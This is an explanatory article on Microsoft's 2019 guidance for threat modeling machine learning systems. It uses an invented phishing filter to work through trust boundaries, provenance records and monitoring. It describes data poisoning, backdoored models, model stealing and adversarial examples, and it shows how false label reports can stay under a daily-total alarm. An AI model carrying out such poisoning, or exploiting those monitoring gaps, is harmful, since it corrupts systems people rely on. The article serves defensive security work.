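# Threat Modeling for Machine Learning Systems: Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle Guidance on Data, Models and Dependencies

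## What Microsoft published in 2019 and the practice it extends

Threat modeling means examining a system's design methodically to work out what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and what to do about it. Microsoft requires its software teams to do this as part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its set of security practices for each stage of building software. In November 2019 the company added a supplement for machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The supplement, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), gives teams a list of questions for security reviews and a catalog of eleven attacks. It is written for readers who already know the older practice, including its diagrams and most of its vocabulary.

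### The SDL and its threat models

The SDL grew out of the Trustworthy Computing initiative, which Bill Gates announced in an email to Microsoft employees in January 2002. It has five core phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification, release), with staff training before them and incident response after. According to Microsoft, every development team in the company must follow it. Teams create threat models in the design phase and must keep them current as the product changes. Reviewers check the models for accuracy and completeness before any release.

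In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack, then in charge of the SDL's threat modeling, traced the method to a 1999 internal document by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder, "The threats to our products". Early versions relied on brainstorming, which even experts struggled to make complete and repeatable. Later versions had nine or eleven steps, some too difficult for an ordinary engineer. By 2008 the company had settled on four: draw a diagram of the system, list the threats, choose mitigations, and validate the result. Microsoft's current SDL page, *Threat Modeling*, adds a first step, defining the security requirements, but the core is the same.

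The drawing is a data flow diagram, and it needs only four kinds of element:

- An external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a user or another company's system.
- A process is running code.
- A data store holds data at rest, in a database or a file.
- A data flow is the movement of information between the other elements.

The team then draws trust boundaries across the diagram, using dashed lines to mark where data or control passes between parts that it trusts to different degrees. The first boundary is usually between the public internet and a private network. The team looks hardest at these boundaries, and Microsoft's training page *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* treats every flow that crosses one as needing authentication, authorization and validation. Shostack reported that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, and he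 defended the format by arguing that many attacks on software involve data moving through the software.

*Template Sample* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005), for example, models a web shop where anyone can browse and search a catalog, registered customers can place orders, and a few administrators can edit the catalog. The customers and administrators are external entities, the web server is a process, and the product database is a data store. Search terms, passwords and orders are data flows. There are trust boundaries at the firewall and at the database, which trusts any call that arrives under the web application's identity. The owners want to protect customer details, keep the site up 99.99 percent of the time, and stop unauthorized people from changing the catalog, especially the prices.

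For the second step, Microsoft uses STRIDE, a set of six threat types whose initials spell the name. The team asks which of the six could happen at each element of the diagram. In the table, the examples for repudiation and denial of service adapt those on Microsoft's training page, and the other four follow threats that Meier and colleagues listed for the shop.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the web shop |
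|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | An attacker captures a customer's login cookie and shops under that name |
| Tampering | Changing something without authority | An attacker types a database command into a form and alters prices |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | A customer disowns an order that the logs failed to record |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | An eavesdropper reads passwords on their way to the server |
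| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of requests takes the shop offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those granted | An attacker takes over the web server and runs commands on the database |

Not every threat type applies to every element. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), Michael Howard explained that a flow from browser to web server is open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while a process is open to all six types. He also described a case where checking each element against the list exposed a gap. A customer monitored critical infrastructure through remote devices and had encrypted the link to them, which addressed tampering and disclosure on the flow, but nothing authenticated the devices. An attacker could have replaced one with a rogue device that kept reporting normal operation while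 the real equipment came under attack.

The next step is mitigation, for which the SDL's training materials ranked four options, according to Shostack: redesign the system to remove the threat, use a standard defense, devise a new one with caution, or accept the risk under the company's policy. The web shop's search box gets a standard defense. The home page accepts only strings of fewer than 50 letters and numbers, and the application then passes the string to the database as a single parameter, so the database looks it up as text instead of executing it. The last step, validation, means checking that the diagram still matches the code, that the team has gone through STRIDE for each element, and that every threat has a mitigation.

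Microsoft derived its table of threats per element from an analysis of past vulnerabilities, and Shostack described the result as focused on the kinds of issue for which Microsoft ships updates. He did not claim that it applied everywhere, and he expected organizations with other problems to extend or replace it.

### What a trained model adds

To train a model that filters spam, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of messages that people have labeled as junk or wanted mail. Inference is using the trained model to produce an output from a new input, such as classifying a newly arrived message. The model may also return a confidence score, a number that expresses how strongly it favors an answer, such as 0.97 for junk. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants or performs worse.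 The US standards institute, in NIST (2025), counts both inserted and modified examples as poisoning. By its account, the first such attacks came in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam classification. Both came more than a decade before Microsoft wrote its guidance.

The mail classifier differs from the web shop in that its behavior depends on its training data as well as its code. Somebody who reads the shop's code can work out what it will do with the contents of its database. With the classifier, even if the training algorithm's code is correct and unchanged, two different sets of training messages will produce two different classifiers. The store of training messages therefore needs the kind of protection that developers give to source code, a comparison Microsoft (2026) drew when it announced an extension of the SDL for AI.

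Two habits of ordinary threat modeling work less well for machine learning systems. The first is validating input by its form. Rules about length and permitted characters can determine whether a search string is acceptable, but they can't determine whether a message labeled as junk was labeled correctly, so a poisoned training example may pass every check.

The other is the idea of authority. Howard defined tampering as the unauthorized ability to change something, but a person who reports wanted mail as junk is using a button the service gave to everyone. A team could apply STRIDE to the training store, find its access controls sound, and never ask about the people who legitimately contribute data to it. Microsoft's current SDL instructions, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, warn that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch, and tell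 teams to challenge assumptions such as the benign intent of all authenticated users. But Shostack had found that advice to think like an attacker meant nothing to many engineers, who were also reluctant to admit it. The advice is even harder to follow for a security engineer who has never trained a model. Specific questions are more useful to such an engineer, and the 2019 guidance consists mainly of questions.

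### Origin and aim of the guidance

Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote the document for a working group on engineering practices within AETHER, Microsoft's internal committee on AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Microsoft says the committee guides engineers who develop machine learning systems. An earlier paper, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, which Microsoft (2019) introduced in a February blog post, raised the strategic issues for security engineering leaders across the industry. Marshall and colleagues refer readers to that paper for an introduction to the new threats. Their own document is for people who take part in design reviews.

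The guidance starts from the observation that the skills of security engineers and data scientists seldom overlap. A security engineer may know every way into a database but not how the data in it could make a model go wrong, and a data scientist may notice a drop in accuracy without suspecting that someone caused it. The guidance is meant to help the two groups discuss threats and mitigations in a structured way without either having to learn the other's job. It therefore has two parts. The first, described as a playbook for threat modeling discussions, is for both groups. The second details attacks and defenses and is primarily for data scientists who may have to implement the defenses.

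The guidance covers products with machine learning at their core, such as a junk-mail classifier, and products that only interact with or depend on a machine learning service, such as a photo application that sends its pictures to a third party's face recognition system. Including the second kind widens the audience considerably, since a team can fall under the guidance without having trained a model.

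The guidance does not replace ordinary SDL work. Marshall and colleagues insist that the established requirements are the foundation because, as they explain under their eleventh threat, attacking the software beneath a model is still easier than attacking the learning layer directly. Patching a web server therefore takes priority over reviewing exotic attacks.

### The review questions

The first part has three groups of questions, each under an instruction. In the first group, teams assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its provider, and consider how they would detect this and recover. In the second, they identify how their product could hurt customers, online or in the physical world. The third covers dependencies, meaning both outside suppliers of data and models and the customers and partners who build products on the service. Each group also has a short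 summary, a list of example attacks, and pointers to the relevant threats in the second part.

The guidance lists 51 questions under the heading "Questions to Ask in a Security Review", counting each separate line as one and including sub-questions. Some lines contain two questions, and two lines are instructions. Of the 51, 28 are in the data group, 8 are under harm and 15 are under dependencies; 18 are sub-questions. The emphasis on data is deliberate, since Microsoft called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time.

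Questions about access to the model are spread across all three headings, so a team that cares mostly about access has to read all three lists. The data list includes a question about whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which affect what outsiders can learn by querying it. The harm list includes one about whether someone could keep querying the model until it discloses training data, and the dependencies list includes one about which customers have access at all.

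### The eleven threats

The second part describes the attacks one by one. An entry normally has a description, an example, mitigations, a severity rating and a "traditional parallel". The parallel is a familiar kind of security failure that resembles the new one and helps a security engineer reason about it. For a tampered model in a public collection, one parallel is an app store that unknowingly hosts malware.

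| No. | Threat | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial perturbation | An attacker subtly alters an input to get a wrong or less confident answer from a model in use |
| 2 | Data poisoning | An attacker contaminates the training data, to cause particular errors or to spoil the model generally |
| 3 | Model inversion | An attacker reconstructs private training data by searching for inputs that raise the model's confidence |
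| 4 | Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| 5 | Model stealing | An attacker recreates the model by sending it ordinary queries and recording the answers |
| 6 | Neural net reprogramming | An attacker uses crafted queries to turn the model to a task its creator never intended |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | An attacker changes something in the real world, such as the light on a stop sign, so that the model misreads it |
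| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | A machine learning supplier provides an algorithm with a hidden means of extracting the customer's private data |
| 9 | Attack on the machine learning supply chain | An attacker tampers with a shared model that other developers download and adapt |
| 10 | Backdoored model | An outside firm hired to train a model returns one that misclassifies inputs of the firm's choosing |
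| 11 | Exploit of software dependencies | An attacker uses an ordinary software flaw beneath the model and leaves the algorithm alone |

The first threat has four variants and the second has two, each with its own parallel and severity, so the second part contains fifteen entries. The entries are uneven. The parallel for model stealing ends in a question mark, apparently out of doubt about the comparison. The entry on reprogramming gives no real parallel and calls the threat an abuse scenario, where disabling the offender's account is more likely than opening a security incident. The entry on physical attacks lists no technique under mitigations, only good security practice in general.

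Siva Kumar and four coauthors wrote the companion taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which gives these attacks common names and also covers accidental failures. For incident responders, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the SDL's bug bar, the table that sets the severity of each kind of security flaw so that teams triage consistently.

### The claim of internal use

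Microsoft released the three documents together in December 2019, in collaboration with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, its partner on the taxonomy. Microsoft's announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, said that hundreds of research papers had appeared on the subject in inconsistent vocabulary, and it described the new guidance as already "in use today at Microsoft". Guidance that product teams have used deserves more confidence than untested guidance, but the announcement names no product reviewed this way and reports no results from such a review.

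The guidance only partly supports the claim. Marshall and colleagues introduce their mitigations as steps that protect Microsoft's products now, but many of the entries summarize academic papers, and the guidance doesn't identify which of those methods the company had deployed. In two places they say that the work was still to be done. They recommend differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that no single record leaves a detectable trace, against membership inference, but call it a nascent field at Microsoft. They also recommend homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, against a malicious provider, but report little current investment in it. The safer reading is that teams were using the questions and some of the defenses, while the rest was a research agenda.

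Microsoft called all three publications living documents that would change with the threats. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack welcomed the release and wished that such threat models had names and version numbers, so that people could discuss them more precisely. The guidance carries its original date of November 2019, and Microsoft still listed it among its security engineering documentation in 2026.

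## Drawing the machine learning system and its trust boundaries

A threat model begins with a drawing of the system, and with machine learning the hard part is deciding how much to include. The example from here on is an invented phishing filter that a company uses in its own mail service and also sells to other businesses. The filter is a classifier that estimates whether a message impersonates a trusted party to obtain passwords or money.

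### The mail filter

The mail service gives its users a "report phishing" button. Messages that users report enter the training data as phishing, and messages they open but don't report enter as legitimate. This gives the company 250,000 labeled messages a day, of which 2 percent, or 5,000, are phishing. Each night a training job updates the classifier with the new messages.

The team also relies on other people's work. It started from a pretrained text model, which somebody else had trained on a large body of writing and uploaded to a public hub, a website where anyone can share models. The team supplements the users' messages with a public corpus of sample mail. The publisher distributes this corpus as a list of web addresses, so the team has to fetch the text from many websites that neither the team nor the publisher controls. Open-source libraries do most of the computing, both in training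 and in use.

The filter gives each message a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (phishing). The mail service quarantines any message with a high score before the recipient sees it. Business customers submit messages from their own mail systems through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and receive the score in return.

### What belongs in the drawing

Marshall and colleagues require the threat model to cover training data stores, the systems that host them, and every outside supplier of data or models. A diagram of this service therefore needs to show these as well as the running parts, which engineers would probably draw first: the customers, the API, the scoring software and the model file it loads.

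Microsoft's guidance doesn't specify where the diagram should stop. In January 2020, Adam Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that how to scope such an analysis was still an open question. One workable rule is to trace backward from the running model. The model file came from the training job, which read labeled messages, corpus text and the base model, and ran on libraries. The messages came from senders, and their labels came from recipients. The trace ends at parties whose systems the team can't redesign, such as the model hub, and the team draws those as external entities.

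The data sources at the far end of the trace are also the easiest part of the system to reach. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, published by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) distinguished three areas open to attack: the deployed system, the engineering process that produces it, and the sources of its data. They considered data sources the most remote from the model's behavior, but thought an attacker might find them particularly easy to manipulate undetected. In the mail filter, mislabeling a message takes one click and much less skill than breaking into the scoring service.

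The scope also depends on which kinds of harm the drawing covers. In Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, Shostack noted that some people who discuss machine learning threats mean threats to the systems, while others mean threats from them. An attacker can corrupt the mail filter, but the filter can also harm a user by quarantining a hospital's appointment letter. The drawing therefore has to include the flow from the filter back to the mailbox.

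### The elements and the boundaries

| Kind of element | In the mail filter |
|---|---|
| External entities | Senders of mail (anyone on the internet); mail users; business customers; the corpus publisher and the websites on its list; the model hub; the public repositories that distribute the libraries |
| Processes | Mail service; label collector; corpus fetcher; training job; scoring service |
| Data stores | Training store, with the labeled messages and the fetched corpus; model store, with the base model and every version trained from it; log of customers' queries and scores |

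All three data stores sit in one cloud storage account. When a message arrives from a sender, the scoring service scores it, and the mail service either quarantines or delivers it. If the recipient opens it, the label collector copies it to the training store as phishing or legitimate. At night the training job reads that store and writes a new model to the model store, and the scoring service loads the new model.

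For most of the training examples, therefore, an outside sender writes the text and an outside recipient determines the label. One person can do both by sending phishing messages to their own account, opening them and not reporting them.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Would a diagram of the deployed service alone include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and mail service | Messages from any sender | Yes |
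| Business customers and scoring service | Messages in, scores out | Yes |
| Mail users and label collector | Reports, and the absence of reports, which both become labels | No |
| Listed websites and corpus fetcher | Whatever text each site serves on the day | No |
| Model hub and model store | The base model's file | No |
| Storage account and everything with a key or link to it, including the training job | Stored messages and models, to read and possibly to change | No |
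| Library repositories and the company's machines | Code that runs in training and scoring | In part: only the scoring libraries |
| Training environment and production | A new model each night | In part: the model appears as a file with no history |

A diagram of the deployed service would omit four of the eight boundaries and include two others only in part. Engineers working from it would check how customers log in and whether the API limits the size of a message. They might draw the report button, since it is part of the mail service's web page, but it would look like a harmless request to move a message to another folder. The button matters to security because the flow behind it ends in the training store. The security blogger wunderwuzzi23 also included the training side in *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, giving training, validation and test images their own entry in a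 threat model of an image classifier called Husky AI.

### Assuming that the data is already bad

Marshall and colleagues told teams to assume that the data and the provider were compromised because no standard methods existed for detecting or mitigating poisoning, and many teams trained on uncurated public data. Since a team couldn't count on noticing an attack, it had to plan as though one had already happened.

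Microsoft's guidance gives the example of a company that trains its models on oil futures data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the site through a flaw in how it handles database commands, and can then change the figures at will. The company keeps training on the data with no sign that anything is wrong. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because encryption can only show that the figures came from the right website, and the altered figures do come from there.

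In an ordinary system, the team validates data where it enters and trusts it afterward. Under the assumption of compromise, the team still treats the mail filter's messages and corpus text as suspect after storing them, so it draws a trust boundary between the storage account and the training job. A conventional diagram might have put both in one trusted zone because the company owns them.

The assumption is useful for planning and doesn't require anyone to inspect every message, which would be impossible at 250,000 a day. Suppose one website on the corpus list has been serving altered text since March. The team would need to find the text from that site, remove it and retrain. If the team had saved the text without recording the web addresses, it would have to throw out the whole corpus.

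### The 38-terabyte exposure

Microsoft's own AI researchers had a data store that did not get proper attention. In July 2020, eight months after the date on the guidance, a public GitHub page began linking to a download of their image recognition models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants access to anyone who has the link. In September 2023, Microsoft and the security company Wiz both published accounts of what the link had exposed.

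According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token opened the entire storage account, not just the models. The account held another 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' workstations that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The token also gave full control, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten files. Wiz considered this access especially serious because the models were in a file format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker could have planted malicious code in the models and reached everyone who followed the download instructions. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but an update that month extended it to October 2051.

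Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the token was overly permissive and that the backups and messages belonged to two former employees. It revoked the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. The company found that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk, but it did not discuss the passwords that Wiz had seen. It also did not say whether the token allowed write access, so the claim that outsiders could have altered the models comes only from Wiz. Neither company reported that anyone had altered them.

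The incident supports including host systems in the scope. The danger came from the storage account that held the public models, because the same key also gave access to private backups. A diagram showing only the models would have looked harmless, since Microsoft meant people to download them. Wiz recommended a dedicated storage account for anything an organization shares externally. The mail filter has a similar weakness, because users' messages, models and customers' queries share one account. The team should move any model to a separate account before publishing it.

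A diagram might not have shown the link itself. Wiz explained that people generate these tokens on their own computers, so the cloud service has no record of them and the storage account still looks private to an administrator. A diagram from the design phase would have included only the access the researchers intended to give. Microsoft's scans of its public repositories did detect the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. It says it has since fixed the cause and extended its detection to any token with excessive permissions or lifetime. It recommends that tokens last an hour or less.

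The incident is good evidence that storage for machine learning needs the scrutiny Marshall and colleagues had called for. It is weak evidence about how well the guidance works, because neither account mentions whether anyone had made a threat model of the release.

### Shostack's two objections

Marshall and colleagues headed their review questions "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries", which puzzled Shostack. He took the advice to mean that teams should consider where their training data comes from and recognize the trust boundaries there. He didn't see why this changed his view of boundaries, since it only meant keeping track of all of them. He suggested that asking whether a team trains on user-supplied inputs amounts to asking whether it has drawn a diagram that includes its training data.

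The mail filter supports his view. All eight boundaries fit the SDL's ordinary definition, and the four standard elements were enough to draw the whole system. A team that had drawn everything would have found the label collector and the corpus fetcher without special guidance.

Shostack's other objection was that without a diagram, nobody can tell where the attacker is. It concerned the companion taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which records whether each attack requires the attacker to violate traditional notions of access and authorization. The taxonomy states that no special privileges are needed in its first scenario, where somebody adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. Shostack sketched the kind of X-ray system he imagined and disagreed. An attacker might get an image, even from Instagram, and alter it, but he argued that they would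 need permission to write to the store of clinical images before the model would read it. He added that altering the image was already tampering, which is a traditional misuse.

In the mail filter, the same attack requires no privileges because the mail service accepts messages from anyone. The attacker's position matters as much for poisoning. A mail user can mislabel messages in their own accounts, the owner of a listed website can change the corpus text that comes from that site, and a person with a key to the storage account can rewrite everything in it. The guidance calls all of this data poisoning, but removing a website from the corpus list doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a key.

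Marshall and colleagues never mention data flow diagrams, presumably because the SDL already requires them. Their questions are less useful to a team that doesn't already draw these diagrams. For a team that does, the questions are a reminder of flows that engineers tend to leave out. Shostack called the refinements to diagramming helpful, though he also worried that review questions would come too late in a project. The guidance's instruction to assume compromise also sets a default level of trust, which a diagram can't do. A complete drawing of the mail filter would include the boundary between the listed websites and the corpus fetcher, but without that instruction, a team that knew and respected the publisher might well decide that nothing there needed checking.

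### Three ways to find threats on the drawing

Even a complete drawing doesn't reveal unfamiliar attacks. Shostack did not expect analysts using STRIDE to find perturbation attacks unless they had special training. Three published methods are meant to make up for a lack of that training. The mail filter's training store is a good test of these methods because it is valuable and outsiders can influence it.

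The team goes through the eleven attacks on Microsoft's list and considers whether each could affect the store. Data poisoning could. For the targeted variant, Marshall and colleagues give the example of submitting antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to block it, and a mail user could do the same to a competitor's newsletters. Model inversion and membership inference also apply, since they reveal the store's contents through the model's answers. The list is quick to use, and most entries include mitigations. But it has no entry for someone using a leaked key to copy the store, as could have happened in the 38-terabyte exposure. Marshall and colleagues leave such threats to ordinary SDL work.

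*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts from assets, the things worth protecting at each stage of a model's life. For each asset, the team works out how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property. For example, a loss of integrity is tampering, and a loss of authenticity is spoofing. The security properties are defined to suit machine learning. A model counts as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a mail filter that answered every query instantly with meaningless scores would be unavailable. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adds questions about failures, such as how somebody could abuse or misuse the asset. The questions are based on a technique that began in military engineering and spread to aerospace.

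Labeled data fails, in their analysis, when enough items go missing, enough spurious items get in, or enough labels change. Their worked case, a system for predicting equipment failures at a European renewable energy company, shows why it helps to separate these failures. Devices at the power stations sign every reading, which stops an attacker from injecting false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't prevent anyone from flipping them. The mail filter has the same gap. Signing each message on arrival could prove that nobody had altered the text, but it wouldn't protect the label, which comes later from the recipient's click.

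The step from failures to properties is less reliable. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection from changes by unauthorized third parties, which, like Howard's definition of tampering, leaves out users with a report button. A team that started from the definition could dismiss false reports, even though flipped labels are on the list of failures. Mauri and Damiani's table also links labeled data only to spoofing and tampering, so the team would consider the theft of users' mail only if it listed the raw messages as a separate asset. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also include STRIDE in a framework for securing every phase of machine learning operations, with a pedestrian detection system as their case study.

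The Berryville method gives engineers a ready-made drawing to start from. McGraw and colleagues broke a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs, and described 78 risks in them. An engineer matches the parts of a real system to these components and works through the risks of each. The training store corresponds to the datasets component, which has seven risks. For poisoning, McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. For the mail filter, that fraction depends on whether engineers count all messages or only phishing labels. Fifty false reports a day would make up 0.02 percent of the day's messages but about 1 percent of its phishing labels.

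The analysis also covers problems that can arise without an attacker. One is a feedback loop, in which a model's output ends up in its training data. McGraw and colleagues mention a rumor that Google's translation system once trained on its own translations. In the mail filter, users never see quarantined messages and so can't report them. Each night's training data therefore lacks the phishing the filter was best at catching.

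The table compares what each method finds for the training store, including problems that a method places under a neighboring part of the system.

| Problem | Microsoft's attack list | STRIDE-AI | Berryville analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users report wanted mail as phishing | Targeted data poisoning | Flipped labels | Misleading supervision |
| An attacker fills the store with random examples | Indiscriminate data poisoning | Spurious items | Poisoning |
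| Somebody deletes the reports of one phishing campaign | Absent, though a review question covers control over deletion | Missing items | Poisoning, in a broad sense |
| Somebody copies the stored messages directly | Absent | Disclosure, under raw data | Insecure storage |
| An outsider recovers messages by querying the model | Model inversion, membership inference | Disclosure, under deployed models | Data confidentiality, under raw data |
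| Quarantine distorts the next night's training data | Absent | Unrepresentative selection, under raw data | Feedback loop, under raw data |

The Berryville analysis has the widest coverage here but is hard to use. Shostack reviewed it in February 2020, in Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday*, and found that some risks overlapped. He couldn't tell, for instance, which issues belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage. Some risks also described an attacker's actions, while others described the effects of a failure. McGraw and colleagues had analyzed the components but not the flows between them, where the mail filter has most of its trust boundaries. Shostack concluded that the work was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". It also has only two controls for datasets, which concern how well the training, validation and test data match and don't deal with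 poisoning.

A team with one afternoon would do best to check each of the eight boundaries against Microsoft's list and run the usual STRIDE pass, which would catch the leaked key. The failure questions from STRIDE-AI are the most valuable addition, because a flipped label is a failure even if the person who flipped it had permission. The 78 risks are better suited to a longer project, where an engineer has time to discard those that don't apply.

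## Asking where training data comes from and how tampering would show

The drawing of the mail filter shows where training data enters the system. The team's next job is to find out who could tamper with the data it collects or receives directly, and whether the team would notice. Marshall and colleagues provide a long list of questions about this, most of which fall under four tasks: knowing the sources, validating what arrives, detecting tampering and recovering from it. They don't describe a satisfactory answer, so the table gives one for each task, with evidence that a reviewer could request.

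| Task | A good answer contains | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Know the sources | Every source, and every person and program that can add, change or delete its data | The current permissions on the training store; the history of ten examples that the reviewer picks at random |
| Validate what arrives | Rules for the form of the data, and some check that the labels are true | Yesterday's rejected items with reasons; the latest hand check of labels |
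| Detect tampering | What the team measures, its normal range, and who responds to an alarm | The alarm log; the result of a drill in which a colleague planted false labels |
| Recover | The last model known to be clean, and the time needed to restore and retrain it | The record of a rehearsal |

Evidence that a team can go back to an old model matters more than the team's answer that it can. A team that has never done so may believe it could, then discover during an incident that nobody kept the file.

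### Knowing the sources and who can write to them

The list of who can write to the mail filter's training data should include programs as well as the senders, the recipients and anyone with a key to the storage account. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that outside software used in training could give a malicious component access to the data. A library that only needs to read the training data should therefore not have permission to write to it.

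Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022* reports that a later Microsoft risk assessment called for models to use data only from trusted sources. The mail filter's team can't follow that rule because the filter has to learn from phishing emails, which criminals write. So the team has to record which source each example came from.

Marshall and colleagues call this record of provenance and lineage essential but don't say what it should contain. A usable record for one training example has six fields.

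| Field | For one reported message | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The sender's address, and the account that reported the message | Finding everything else from the same sender or account |
| Time | Received 3 May at 09:12, reported at 09:40 | Limiting a search to the period of an attack |
| Collector | Label collector, version 4.1 | Finding examples that a faulty collector handled |
| Transformations | Removed attachments, replaced names with placeholders | Repeating the processing from the original |
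| Content hash | A fingerprint of the stored text and label | Detecting later changes |
| Model versions | The model trained that night, and every model derived from it | Deciding which models to withdraw |

A content hash is a short string computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. The training job can recompute the hashes each night and reject examples that don't match. The hash has to cover the label as well as the text, or somebody could flip labels unnoticed. The team also has to keep the hashes outside the storage account that holds the data. The leaked token in the 38-terabyte exposure gave full control of an account, so anyone holding it could have rewritten both the data and any hashes stored there.

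For added protection, the team lists the day's hashes in one file and signs the file with a secret key stored elsewhere. The training job verifies the signature before it starts. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the listed data since the team signed it, but a label could still have been wrong when it arrived.

Commercial tools can do part of the recordkeeping. Microsoft's *Securing the Future*, a later blog series on protecting AI systems, assigns provenance, labels and lineage to Purview, the company's data governance product.

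Marshall and colleagues also ask whether a team documents user-supplied data in the style of *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The creator of a dataset answers a fixed list of questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Several of the questions bear on security, including whether the dataset relies on links to outside resources, how the creator validated the collection procedure, and whether anyone checks contributions from outsiders.

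A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, while a provenance record describes a single example. The mail filter's datasheet would state that labels come from users' reports, which should alert a reviewer to the risk of false reports but wouldn't help anyone find them. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found no specific security questions in the format and proposed four:

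- Does the dataset's purpose make it a likelier target?
- Did its creators take measures against attacks?
- Is there a list of known attacks on it?
- Will it receive security updates?

Appel acknowledged that published answers could help attackers, and that developers often neglect the existing formats or only partly fill them in. The mail filter's team could avoid helping attackers by keeping its security answers in an internal version.

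### Validating reports from users and customers

Checks on form are still useful. The label collector can reject a message it can't parse, or a report about a message the user never received. But a false report about a real message passes these checks, so the team needs a second source to judge whether the label is true.

The team can compare reports with how other recipients treat the same message. If 400 people receive a newsletter and only a few new accounts report it, the team can hold those labels back. Analysts can also check a random sample by hand. If 100 of the day's 5,100 reports are false, a sample of 200 would contain about four of them. Honest users also report newsletters by mistake, so the analysts would have to notice that the four concern the same sender to suspect tampering. Limiting reports per account helps against one busy attacker but not against somebody with 100 accounts.

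Marshall and colleagues ask separately about customers who provide training data, including what happens if the data is malicious and aimed at the service itself. The mail filter's business customers only submit messages for scoring, but they would probably like to send corrections when a score is wrong. A customer's login identifies the company that sent a correction but doesn't show whether the correction is right. The safer design would confine most of the harm from a malicious customer to that customer's own results. It applies each customer's corrections there, and adds them to the shared training store only after somebody has checked a sample.

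Microsoft encountered hostile users with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because of its abusive posts. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, counts Tay as a successful case of poisoning through malicious input. Poisoning was not the only cause, since users could also get Tay to repeat their words on request, which requires no learning. Either way, the abuse came from ordinary accounts in correctly formatted messages, so neither requiring a login nor checking the format would have stopped it.

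Three of the guidance's questions fit Tay closely: whether a team uses reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on uncurated public content, what trolling would look like to the product, and how the team handles data that is properly formatted but overtly biased. The mail filter's training job runs only at night, which gives it a safeguard that a system learning during a conversation lacks. The team could hold suspicious labels for a few more days, but the filter would then learn about new phishing campaigns more slowly.

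### Why an alarm on the daily total misses an attack

Marshall and colleagues advise teams to guard against poisoning by measuring how training data varies from day to day and raising an alarm when it shifts. An obvious measure for the mail filter is the share of messages users report as phishing, which is normally 2 percent. Someone might file 100 false reports in one day against a competitor's newsletter.

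The share varies by chance even without an attack. If each of n messages has the same independent probability p of being phishing, the standard deviation of the daily share, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.02 and n = 250,000, this is 0.028 percentage points, or 70 messages. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, which here means 0.084 points, or 210 extra reports. The 100 false reports move the share from 2.00 to 2.04 percent, about 1.4 standard deviations, which is too little to trigger the alarm. Real mail also varies with weekdays and phishing campaigns, so a threshold based on past data would have to be even higher.

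The attack is obvious in the newsletter's own figures. Its sender has 400 messages a day, and 100 reports are a quarter of that. At the usual rate, the expected number of reports is 8, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 100 is more than 30 standard deviations too high. The team therefore has to monitor the data in slices, which are separate groups such as senders, reporting accounts, languages or customers.

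Setting a separate alarm for each sender produces more false alarms. An alarm for a high overall share would go off by chance about once in two years. If the 250,000 messages came from 625 senders with 400 messages each, an alarm for each sender would produce about two false alarms a day in total. If they came from 25,000 senders with 10 messages a day each, the total would be about 400 a day, because two reports are enough for a sender that small to cross the threshold.

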